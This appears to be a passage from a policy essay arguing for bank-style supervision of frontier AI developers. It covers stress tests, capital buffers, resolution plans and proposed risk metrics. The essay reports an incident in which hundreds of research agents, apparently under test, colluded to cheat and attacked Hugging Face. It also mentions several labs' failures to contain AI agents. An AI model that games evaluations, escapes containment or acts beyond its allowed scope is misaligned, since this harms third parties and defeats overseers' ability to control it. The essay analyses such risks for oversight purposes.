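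The EU's definition does not fit this case well. The model behind most of the attack was for internal research only, and Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part. OpenAI nevertheless reported the events to the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The case better supports Arbel and colleagues, because the agents did the damage during a test, before the main model had any application for a regulator to examine.

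The case also shows how much tests can miss. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, but hundreds of agents worked together to cheat, which it was not measuring. One outside investigator titled a personal account of the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

It is less clear how far the incident points to catastrophic harm. Amodei, who heads a rival company, fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR's inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. A more immediate danger was that the agents might alter models on Hugging Face. Many developers download those models, so the damage could have spread to everyone who relied on them.

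### Frontier models and the financial system

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 crisis. On 31 August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He warned that frontier models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, which could undermine confidence across the financial system, according to a summary by the FSB (2026). The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* reports that he told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

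The Record compares the warning with a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite data at financial institutions, and restoring the systems could take years. Customers stop trusting their account balances and rush to withdraw their money. This would be systemic risk in the full banking sense, with AI as the trigger. An attack could hit many banks at once because they use the same suppliers, and a run could then spread to banks that had not been attacked.

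Bank regulators can make such a crisis less likely by requiring banks to recover faster, and Bailey wants banks to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch. Regulators have much less influence over which models developers release. Bailey also asked authorities to support the safe release of models, and said many countries still lacked safeguards for it. The letter described a danger that had not yet materialized. The Record reported that software companies were issuing more security fixes, but that nobody had yet seen attackers widely exploit the newly disclosed flaws.

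The letter also raised an ordinary financial risk, one that doesn't depend on what AI models can do. AI companies and the big cloud providers have invested in one another, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports Bailey's concern that these links could transmit shocks across markets. A developer with safe models could still go bankrupt and lose its investors' money, and financial regulators are better equipped than AI specialists to judge how likely that is.

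### A failure at a shared supplier

Banks rely heavily on outside companies for foundation models, and Hsu compares the breadth of this reliance to their dependence on cloud computing. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a few large suppliers to dominate, because size is an advantage in obtaining computing power, skilled staff and data. The effect of a failure depends on whether anyone notices it. If a supplier's model goes offline, its customers know at once and can switch to another model or return to older methods, provided they have prepared.

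AI errors can become a systemic risk when many banks use the same model. Suppose ten banks use AI models to judge loans, and each model has a 5 percent chance of making a serious mistake in a given year. If the models are independent, the chance that five or more banks make a serious mistake in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten banks share one model, that chance rises to 1 in 20. Each bank's own risk is 5 percent in both cases, so an examiner who looked at only one bank would not notice the difference.

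The banks would then have made the same bet without knowing it, which could lead to the forced sales in the earlier example. Danielsson and Uthemann add that if the authorities rely on the same AI system, they may not see the problem until it is too late. A second supplier would protect a bank against an outage, but much less against a hidden error if both suppliers had trained their models in similar ways.

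## The argument for supervising AI developers as banks are supervised

A government worried about AI could write detailed rules, make developers pay for the damage they cause, or test every model before release. All of these would give officials less discretion than bank examiners have. Discretion is risky because officials may use it unfairly, too eagerly or not at all. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that a government should supervise an industry only if it meets all three conditions: no other kind of regulation would achieve the government's aim, the aim matters more than the dangers of discretion, and supervision could succeed.

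Wills thinks frontier AI passes this test. Laid out step by step, the case has five premises:

1. Frontier AI could do very great harm, much of it to people outside the company.
2. The technology changes too fast, and is too poorly understood, for fixed rules to work.
3. The developer holds most of the information that a regulator needs.
4. There are few enough frontier developers for officials to know each one well.
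5. Officials can learn to use discretion well.

### Harm to outsiders

A developer collects the revenue from a new model, but strangers may bear most of the damage if criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer therefore has too little reason to be careful. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes bank supervision as a response to the same kind of conflict, with the supervisor trying to make the bank act in society's interest.

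Bank supervisors have a long record of crises to study, but the largest harms from AI are still forecasts, and Wills acknowledges that many of the most serious risks are speculative. A heavy regime based on a wrong forecast would delay useful products for no benefit. Wills answers that supervision suits this kind of uncertainty because officials can start by collecting information, impose little, and tighten their oversight if evidence of danger appears. This is a good argument for letting officials inspect the companies, but a weaker one for letting them block releases from the first day, when they would know least about which releases to block.

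The forecasts have gained some support since Wills's article came out in early 2025. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, as proof that AI models now matter to national security. Amodei thought that serious biological risks might come next, and that risks from AI acting on its own might follow soon after.

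### Rules that would soon be out of date

Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), professors at the Wharton School, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* in May that bank supervision is the best model for overseeing the leading AI developers. They consider banks too complex for legislation alone and "too dynamic for one-time approval". AI changes even faster than banks do. A law requiring a particular safety test might take years to pass, and by then developers might have a better test, or models might have learned to recognize the old one.

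Schuett and colleagues approach the same problem by asking how specific a legal duty should be. A principle might require only that frontier systems be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol. Rules are easier for companies to follow and for regulators to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, with regulators and outside experts closely watching how developers apply them, while the government urgently builds its own expertise. Over time the regime would probably rely more on rules. Some duties could be rules from the start, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, which doesn't require much theory about AI.

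The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators have little expertise or access, that regulators are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

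Judging is often easier than designing, which reduces some of the tension between saying that regulators lack expertise and trusting them to judge what companies do. A bank examiner who couldn't run a bank can still notice that nobody enforces its lending limit, and an AI examiner could notice that a company released a model before its own safety team had finished testing it.

Companies can fairly complain that, under vague duties, different examiners may treat two developers with the same weakness differently. Wills concedes that supervision can leave firms unsure how to comply and can lead to arbitrary decisions. A company can at least ask its supervisor what they expect, though a new supervisor may give a different answer.

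Supervision can also be too slow. Large banks took well over a year on average to fix the problems the New York Fed's supervisors found, and an AI developer could release and replace several models in that time. An AI supervisor would need much shorter deadlines, and probably the power to delay a release until the developer had fixed an urgent problem.

### Information inside the company

Outsiders can test a public model, but they can't see a developer's unpublished tests, the versions it rejected, or the warnings its engineers sent to managers. Supervisors could ask for all of these. According to Wills, they could also learn how the developer uses AI in its own work and hear about new capabilities before it announces them.

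Access may not be enough for effective supervision. Amodei mentions an objection associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs, so their interventions are burdensome and ineffective. A small team of supervisors also has to rely on the company's own summaries, and managers who want to hide something can discuss it in person. But supervisors have some leverage, because a company they suspect of concealment can expect longer, more expensive investigations.

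OpenAI had warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, but its leaders missed what they meant. An examiner who asked several teams the same question might have made the connection. But an examiner might also have seen the same signs and missed their meaning, as OpenAI did.

Giving officials secrets also gives spies another place to steal them from. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile blog post about the Wharton professors' article, objects that federal employees leak confidential data and that the government defends itself poorly against Chinese espionage. Wills also lists this danger. A partial remedy is to leave the model's weights on the developer's computers and have examiners do their most sensitive work there.

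Information is of limited use to officials who can't act on it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies dangerous capabilities in frontier models and advises the government about them. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI has no power to make a company cooperate or reduce a serious risk that AISI has found.

### A small number of companies

Close supervision is expensive, so it is practical only when there are few firms. The United States has about half a dozen frontier developers at most. With teams the size of the New York Fed's, about 21 people each, supervising six developers would take 126 people. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) reports that Anthropic advertises salaries of around $400,000 for entry-level staff. Even at that rate, paying 126 supervisors would cost about $50 million a year. The companies could easily cover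 this through fees, although Congress might object to paying examiners so much more than other federal employees.

The number of companies may not stay small. A capability that only the leading developers can produce this year tends to become cheaper to reproduce, and some of the companies that reproduce it will publish the weights. Others will be in countries where American officials can't supervise them. If the danger is a known capability, such as skill at hacking, supervising six companies will only delay its spread.

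Supervisors might still do a lot of good with the delay. If new dangers appear first at the frontier, officials there would see them early and could warn those who need to prepare, such as the operators of hospitals and power grids. Wills suggests that supervisors could also influence the order in which models reach different users, so that critical institutions have time to adapt. The government could place lighter duties on smaller developers. The premise therefore seems sound for now, but a supervisor would often have to reconsider which companies it supervises.

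### Whether officials can learn the job

Wills notes that governments already supervise industries in which companies know more than officials do, such as aviation, nuclear power, and food and drugs. Agencies can't usually match private salaries, but they can offer people the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. Agencies also gain expertise by supervising, so one that waits until it has enough experts may never get them.

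Bank supervision's record is open to criticism. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank all had supervisors, yet they failed in spring 2023 and were three of the four largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets (Tarullo 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*). *Experts Everywhere* argues that the examiners missed the elementary mistake of borrowing for short periods and lending for long ones without keeping the two in balance. It also argues that experts should advise the government's decision-makers, not make the decisions themselves.

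Conti-Brown and Werbach partly answer the democratic objection. They would have the Senate confirm the agency's leaders and let the president remove them, while protecting its expert staff from day-to-day political pressure. The objection about competence is harder to answer. Bank examiners missed a familiar kind of mistake in an industry they had watched for generations, and AI examiners would often be looking for mistakes that nobody has made before. The premise that examiners can spot problems is the weakest of the five, but a government can test it at modest cost by first letting supervisors gather information and give advice, and checking whether they notice problems before the companies do.

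### Where this kind of supervision already exists

Some advocates reach the same conclusion by looking at other industries. They point out that many industries have inspectors, but only finance and nuclear power have dedicated teams that watch individual firms continuously. In both industries, they argue, firms have strong incentives to game fixed requirements, their operations are complicated and hard for outsiders to understand, and conditions can worsen quickly between inspections. Accidents are also damaging enough to justify the expense of continuous supervision, and there are few enough firms to make it affordable.

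Most of these conditions repeat Wills's premises, but the one about gaming is new. If a developer knows which tests a regulator will use, it can train its model to do well on them without making it any safer. A supervisor who can ask for anything is harder to prepare for. AI companies may not game their regulators as much as banks have, though they have plenty of money at stake.

The same advocates warn that explaining why a regime exists does not show that it is a good one, since politicians may have created it for other reasons. Frightening accidents probably led to more regulation of nuclear power than a cost-benefit analysis would support. Old political fights also shaped bank supervision. American Affairs' *The Politics of Bank Supervision* recounts how Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Fed in the 1930s and 1940s, pressed President Roosevelt to make it the only federal bank supervisor.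 Eccles lost, and three agencies still share the work. Someone designing a regime for AI could easily mistake this arrangement for a deliberate safeguard. So the comparison with banks and nuclear plants is more useful as a source of ideas and warnings than as evidence that supervision would work.

### What an AI supervisor would do

Wills would begin with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would then send regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information whenever something worried them, much as bank examiners do.

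Supervisors would read the company's risk assessments, unpublished test results, and records of what its security systems had flagged. They would probably also want logs of model outputs, without customers' names, and the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This text can show that a model was trying to cheat even when its answer looks harmless, although it may not reflect everything that influenced the answer. Supervisors would have less need to see the company's training algorithms, which are among its most valuable secrets.

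Supervisors would interview employees at all levels and attend some internal meetings, most obviously the one where managers decide whether a model is ready for release. There they could see whether anyone from the safety team spoke, how the others replied, and whether the commercial deadline determined the decision.

As in banking, supervisors would mostly check how the company manages its risks, and run their own tests when they had a reason to. They might repeat an evaluation that gave a surprisingly good result. They might test a version of the model without its usual refusals, to see what it could do if a user got around its safeguards. They could also check training data for signs of tampering.

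Wills expects supervisors to achieve most at first by passing good safety practices from one developer to another. For serious risks, they could prohibit or delay a model's deployment, order changes to the model, or undo a deployment. In extreme cases, they could revoke the developer's licence. In ordinary cases, companies would comply mainly because they know these powers exist, as banks do.

### Approval before release

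The main alternative to supervision is for the government, or someone it trusts, to test each model and decide whether the company may release it. Amodei called for this in June 2026, citing the Federal Aviation Administration as the example. An independent tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. This power would apply only to these dangers, to limit favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The idea also has support outside the industry's management. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reported in October that one of the field's "godfathers" also wanted to treat AI like medicine or aviation.

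One advantage of approval is that the company has to produce its evidence by a definite date. Everyone also knows who made the decision, and officials and companies do not need as close a relationship. But a check before release can be much weaker than Amodei's. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the check in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law could not stop a release, and would be limited by the evaluator's capacity to carry it out.

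In a September essay, Amodei drew on bank supervision to propose embedding evaluators in AI companies. The essay cited the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI as reasons for new urgency. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study training as well as the finished models. But Amodei borrowed only part of the banking model, since these outsiders would have a continuous view of the company but almost no power over it. The June proposal had given the government strong powers, mainly for use around release. Wills wants officials to have both the continuous view and the strong powers.

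The regulation of aircraft and banks also overlaps. Wills counts aviation as a supervised industry because the authorities keep watching after they approve a design. A government could combine the two methods for AI, requiring approval for the biggest decisions and using supervisors for the rest.

### Models that stay inside the company

Tests before release protect the public only from models that companies release. Developers use their best models internally for some time before releasing them, and Amodei says these models are already helping to build the next generation. A flawed model used this way could weaken its successors' safeguards. Thieves could also steal it, or it could escape the company's control, before any regulator had scheduled a test.

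These dangers are already real. The Hugging Face attack took place during a test, mostly with a research model. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AISI all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before 24 August 2026. AISI is a government institute, which suggests that official expertise does not guarantee containment either.

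Some important models may never be released to the public. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes how the US Treasury secretary and the Fed chair privately briefed the heads of five major banks on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had decided against a public release and, together with the government, gave a small group of vetted companies access for defensive work. Anthropic cooperated in this case, but a supervisor with a right to information would not have to depend on a developer's cooperation.

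A legislature could try to extend approval requirements to internal use, but it would be hard to define when a developer must apply. A developer may train many versions of a model, try one on a small task, give it access to more systems a week later, and let it write part of the training software the week after that. If each step needed a permit, officials would either slow the work enormously or approve almost everything. A supervisor could follow all of these steps and concentrate on the changes that mattered, such as the first time a model could alter its successor's training without a person checking.

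Continuous supervision also has a limit, because agents act much faster than people. No examiner could have read the messages of 1,200 agents as they wrote them. But a supervisor can check the company's monitoring in advance by asking which experiments it covers, who receives the alarms, and how quickly that person can shut everything down. These questions would have been worth asking at OpenAI, where the alarm came eight days after the break-in.

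### Lawsuits, disclosure and rules on use

Some opponents would rely more on liability, which means making developers pay for harm after it happens. Unlike supervision, this doesn't require officials to predict anything. The company knows its model best and has a financial reason to prevent damage. According to Karpf, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has argued that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable under its existing powers.

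Liability works best for harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace. A developer can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit has little extra effect once the possible damage exceeds that amount. Victims of a cyberattack may also be unable to prove which model the attackers used. Wills considers liability a poor tool for dangers to society as a whole, such as help with making weapons. People disagree even about whether reform should increase or reduce liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if the developers voluntarily obtain certification from a government-authorized private body.

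Others would start with disclosure. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, favours reporting requirements, transparency and whistleblower protection, arguing that they improve security without significantly hindering innovation and leave the government free to do more later. Anthropic long took a similar position, and Amodei says the company helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become definite enough to justify binding regulation.

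A reporting duty also leaves the company to decide, at least at first, whether an event counts. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", and the Institute for Law & AI explains that the scope of this duty depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, and the institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A supervisor could have asked about the incident without first settling whether OpenAI had a duty to report it. Still, disclosure takes little effort and would provide most of the information a supervisor needs, so governments have little reason to delay requiring it while they debate supervision.

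A third group would regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a central debate in AI policy, and proposes regulating large developers instead of either. Rules on use suit harms that depend on the setting, as in hiring or medicine, but they would not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

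### Distrust of the companies, and a public supervisor

Some critics are suspicious of a proposal simply because of who makes it. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) reported calls for lawmakers to listen to independent experts when technology executives ask for regulation. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and would benefit if the government made its rivals adopt practices it already has. Karpf adds that bank supervisors are inside banks only because the government requires it. Without that requirement, a better comparison might be with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

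This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators but a weak one to Wills's proposal, in which the law would compel companies to admit supervisors and obey them. Karpf's point about pay applies to both. An evaluator or supervisor who earns a fifth as much as equally skilled company employees will eventually be tempted to apply for a job at the company.

The fullest reply in public debate came from Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, who agrees with the banking comparison but wants the government to do the supervising. Hughes (2026), in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, a *Financial Times* article published in Arabic by the newspaper *Al Bayan*, proposes a new public office for AI supervision. It would place a resident team of technically skilled supervisors at each frontier developer from the earliest stages of a model's design. The supervisors would also oversee drills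 in which the company's staff must take manual control of an AI system, or shut it down, in an unfamiliar scenario. Hughes thinks Congress failed to regulate social media partly because it took on too many problems, and that it should begin this time with model safety alone.

Congress already had a narrower bill before it, the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill includes transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency power, and would override some state laws. Hughes objects that developers would hire their own evaluators, although the government would certify the evaluators. Before 2008, bond issuers similarly paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and this conflict of interest damaged the ratings' credibility. Hughes also wants an independent public body with its own supervisors inside the companies, which the bill does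 not include.

Hughes concedes that bank supervisors have sometimes identified a danger and done nothing effective about it, and that some administrations have tried to reduce the job to checklists. The new office would therefore need people who understand the technology and are willing to use their powers. To keep senior examiners independent, it would move them to another company after three years, rather than the OCC's limit of five. Hughes chose the shorter period because AI changes so quickly, but an examiner who needs a year to learn how a company trains its models would have only two years left to use that knowledge.

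## Which banking tools have a counterpart for AI

Bank examiners have other tools besides access and judgement. Large banks must hold a set amount of capital, go through stress tests and plan for their own failure, and regulators publish guidance on how banks should check their mathematical models. Regulators designed these tools for financial losses, and some apply to AI much better than others.

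### Capital requirements

Regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses. They set the minimum as a percentage of the bank's "risk-weighted" assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), the minimum is 4.5 percent for every large bank. Each must also meet a stress buffer of at least 2.5 percent, and the banks that matter most to the global financial system must meet a surcharge of at least 1 percent.

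Suppose a bank must meet the lowest total for that last group, 8 percent. It has $50 billion of business loans, which count in full, $40 billion of mortgages, which count at half their value, and $10 billion of government bonds, which count as zero. Some of the business loans then go bad:

| $ billion | Before | After losing 2.5 | After losing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 100 | 97.5 | 96 |
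| Owed to depositors and lenders | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Capital | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 70 | 67.5 | 66 |
| Capital ratio | 12% | 8.7% | 6.7% |

After the smaller loss, the bank still meets its requirement. After the larger one, it can still repay everybody, but it falls short of 8 percent. HelloBanker's *US Federal Reserve Board announces final individual capital requirements for large banks* explains that this shortfall automatically restricts dividends and executives' bonuses. The bank therefore has to start rebuilding its capital while it is still solvent, and no official has to prove that its managers did anything wrong.

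Regulators still disagree about how much capital is enough. National Mortgage News reported in *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* that US proposals, together with changes to the stress test, would cut the largest banks' capital requirements by 4.8 percent.

A law could make AI developers keep reserves or buy insurance to compensate victims of ordinary accidents. The sums would probably be far too small for a catastrophe. Amodei fears an incident costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and a $10 billion reserve would cover about 3 percent of a $300 billion loss. Money also can't make up for deaths the way it can repay a deposit.

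Insurance would spread the cost over many companies and give insurers their own reasons to inspect developers. But insurers would have to price the risk with hardly any record of claims. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article about banks' use of AI, notes that insurers have had standard wording since January for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, and that AI suppliers' contracts cap their liability at twelve months of fees.

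Another possible buffer is a safety margin below a dangerous level of capability. Suppose a regulator decides that a model able to complete half of a set of hacking tasks needs very strong protection against theft. It could require that protection at 40 percent, so that the developer is ready before a model reaches 50. Like a capital requirement, this forces the developer to act early. But if one version scores 35 percent and the next scores 60, the developer crosses the whole margin in one step. Users may also give the model better tools than the testers did, and so get more out of it. And a margin only gives the developer time to prepare, so it doesn't absorb any of the harm if the preparations fail.

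### Stress tests

The Fed's annual stress test estimates how much capital each large bank would have left after a severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) feeds the scenario and the banks' own data into models it built or chose itself, so a bank can't pass by making optimistic assumptions.

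The models estimate the losses the recession would cause on each kind of loan. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, the 32 banks lose 17.1 percent of their credit card lending over nine quarters but only 1.5 percent of their ordinary mortgages. Total losses are $708 billion, and the banks' combined capital ratio falls from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent. In effect, a bank passes if its capital ratio stays above the 4.5 percent minimum throughout. All 32 banks pass, and First Citizens has the lowest ratio, at 6.7 percent.

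The results normally help to set each bank's stress buffer as well. Capital One's ratio fell by 3.3 percentage points and PNC's by 0.3, so Capital One would normally need the larger buffer. This year's results won't change any bank's buffer, because the Federal Reserve (2026) is keeping the current buffers until 2027, when it will use models that take account of public comments.

Hughes modelled the shutdown drills for AI developers on the Fed's stress test. The drills would cover cases in which an AI system gains control of a power grid, a payment system or a transport network. The Fed published this year's scenarios in February after consulting the public, although Hughes says it keeps them secret so that banks can't rehearse for them. In September, its board voted 6–1 to invite comments on scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years, according to Campbell's *Fed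 finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). Barr cast the vote against, warning that the changes would greatly weaken the test, according to ifeng's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026).

Keeping tests secret matters more for AI than for banks, because training a model for a known test may improve only its score. A bank that prepares for a published stress-test scenario by making safer loans does become safer, at least against that kind of recession.

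Shutdown drills are probably the easiest part to copy. A supervisor could announce without warning that a group of agents had stolen some passwords, then time how long staff took to find every copy, cut off its access and confirm it had stopped. The supervisor could compare these times between companies and from year to year. But a drill mainly tests the staff, and would not show whether a model could avoid shutdown if it tried. Also, while the Fed's models can estimate credit card losses from unemployment, there is no accepted way to estimate damage from a slow response.

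Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop relying on the stress test to set banks' capital requirements. Appel would use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions, ifeng reported. AI supervisors could copy that version of the test, since it doesn't have to produce a capital ratio.

### Resolution plans

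A resolution plan, or "living will", describes how to wind down a large bank without a bailout or a wider panic. It identifies the services the economy can't do without, such as payments, and explains how to keep them going while officials or a court sell or close the rest of the bank. When a smaller bank fails, its shareholders lose their investment, but the FDIC typically sells its deposits to a healthy bank over a weekend so that depositors can pay their bills on Monday.

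If an AI developer ran out of money, another company could take over its model and keep it running for the hospitals and banks that depended on it. A takeover would not help if the model turned out to be dangerous, because the new owner would have the same dangerous model. In that case the service has to stop, and customers may have only hours to switch to something else.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes that developers commit in advance to plans for interrupting or retiring dangerous models, partly because writing such a plan reveals hidden dependencies. A useful plan would specify who can order a withdrawal, which customers provide essential services, and which older model could take over. Someone would need to check whether the older model has the same flaw. The developer's own dependence on the model could be the most awkward part, because engineers who use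 it to write code and watch for intruders might lose those tools during an emergency. For an open-weight model, the plan could cover only the developer's own copies.

Developers have done little of this so far. Mehta notes that earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy included commitments to pause, but that the February 2026 version replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Bank regulators have started with the banks that use AI. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that examiners now ask banks about AI suppliers and "kill switches" in routine examinations. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the OCC's new framework, a bank may test how it would suspend an important AI system and fall back on another process. A developer could withdraw a model with much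 less disruption if its largest customers had already practised working without it.

### Model risk management

Before 2008, banks relied on complicated models that underestimated how many investments could go bad together. The Fed and the OCC responded in April 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7. According to American Banker, each model under this guidance had a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and regular monitoring.

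The guidance that replaced it in April 2026 keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which people with the right expertise examine a model critically. They must be independent enough to stay objective and senior enough to get problems fixed. They check whether the design makes sense and compare the model's outputs with what happened. If a model predicted that 2 percent of a group of loans would default and 5 percent did, the bank would probably adjust or replace it. The Federal Reserve guidance also warns that several models may rely on the same assumption or data, so that one error affects them all.

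Effective challenge would transfer to AI developers almost unchanged. An examiner could ask whether the safety team has the skill to find a problem and the authority to delay a release because of it. Comparing predictions with outcomes would be harder. A developer can predict how often users will get past a model's safeguards, then count how often they do. But if it estimated a one-in-a-million chance that a model would cause a disaster this year, and the true chance were one in a thousand, the year would still almost certainly pass without a disaster. The outcome would therefore be very weak evidence of whether the estimate was right.

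The new guidance is not binding. Examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. The guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to both.

The OCC's November framework for examiners partly fills the gap. It suggests classifying an AI system by the possible consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight. The OCC explains that, by this standard, a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. But according to Morrison Foerster, this framework doesn't create enforceable requirements either. After fifteen years of guidance on models, bank regulators still have no binding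 technical standards for generative AI that an AI supervisor could borrow.

### A proposal to measure the build-up of risk

In a paper published in July 2026, Mehta tries to quantify several banking tools for supervising the models that developers use internally. The proposed system is macroprudential because a weakness at one company may exist at others too. It would start as a voluntary pilot and could later become law. It has two layers, one for handling warnings and one for setting safety requirements.

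In the warning layer, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches and alignment failures. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports and that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess them. Each report would go to one of four expert groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have agreed in advance on emergency steps, such as isolating a network or revoking access. The aim is to ensure that somebody acts on a discovery, which did not happen at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

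The other layer sets "safety buffers", which consist of restrictions and extra testing instead of money. They depend on three measures. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how widely a misaligned model could do damage:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. The most autonomous system in the industry has an A of 1, and the most widely deployed has an R of 1.

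Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measure how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = the sum of (hours × independence × access) for all testers

A tester with full access to the model's internals gets an access weight of 1.0, and one who can only send the model questions gets 0.2. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it, give it long tasks or put it in unfamiliar conditions.

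Mehta works through an imaginary "Model X", a research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and used by about 400 people at the company that developed it. The best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, which give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the calculation uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. That raises the ECAR to about 6.4 × 10^25 and puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25, so a company that discloses less faces tighter controls.

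The testing looks extensive until the weights are applied:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of 0.75, and Model X has 588 hours and a score of 0.62. The company must therefore restrict the agent's network access and stop it from writing to the software pipeline that feeds other systems. The company also can't give the agent more users or tools until independent evaluators have tested the agent further.

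Other events would also trigger action. Controls would tighten at once if a model crossed a preset threshold in a test of dangerous capabilities. The coordinator would look for a shared weakness if the same trick defeated the safeguards of two or more companies at about the same time. Requirements for the whole industry would rise when capabilities were advancing quickly and fall when progress slowed, much as bank regulators can require more capital during a lending boom. Officials would use a "Capability Surge Index" to guide these changes, but they would make the final decision themselves and explain it publicly.

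Mehta offers the weights and thresholds as illustrations and reports no experiments. The choice of weights strongly affects how many hours of testing are needed. Model X is 412 weighted hours short. The government institute could make up the shortfall in 412 hours with full access, but would need 1,030 hours with its current access. By the formula alone, the company's own team could also make it up in about 1,370 hours, with no more outside testing.

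Measuring autonomy and reach against the industry's leader causes a more serious problem. If a rival built an agent twice as autonomous, Model X's autonomy score would halve. Its ECAR would drop to about 3.2 × 10^25, and the model would leave the strictest tier even though it had not changed. If every company's agents became more autonomous at the same rate, ECAR would not reflect the change. The surge index relies partly on ECAR, so it could miss the shared build-up it is supposed to detect, unless its other inputs, such as benchmark results, reflected that build-up.

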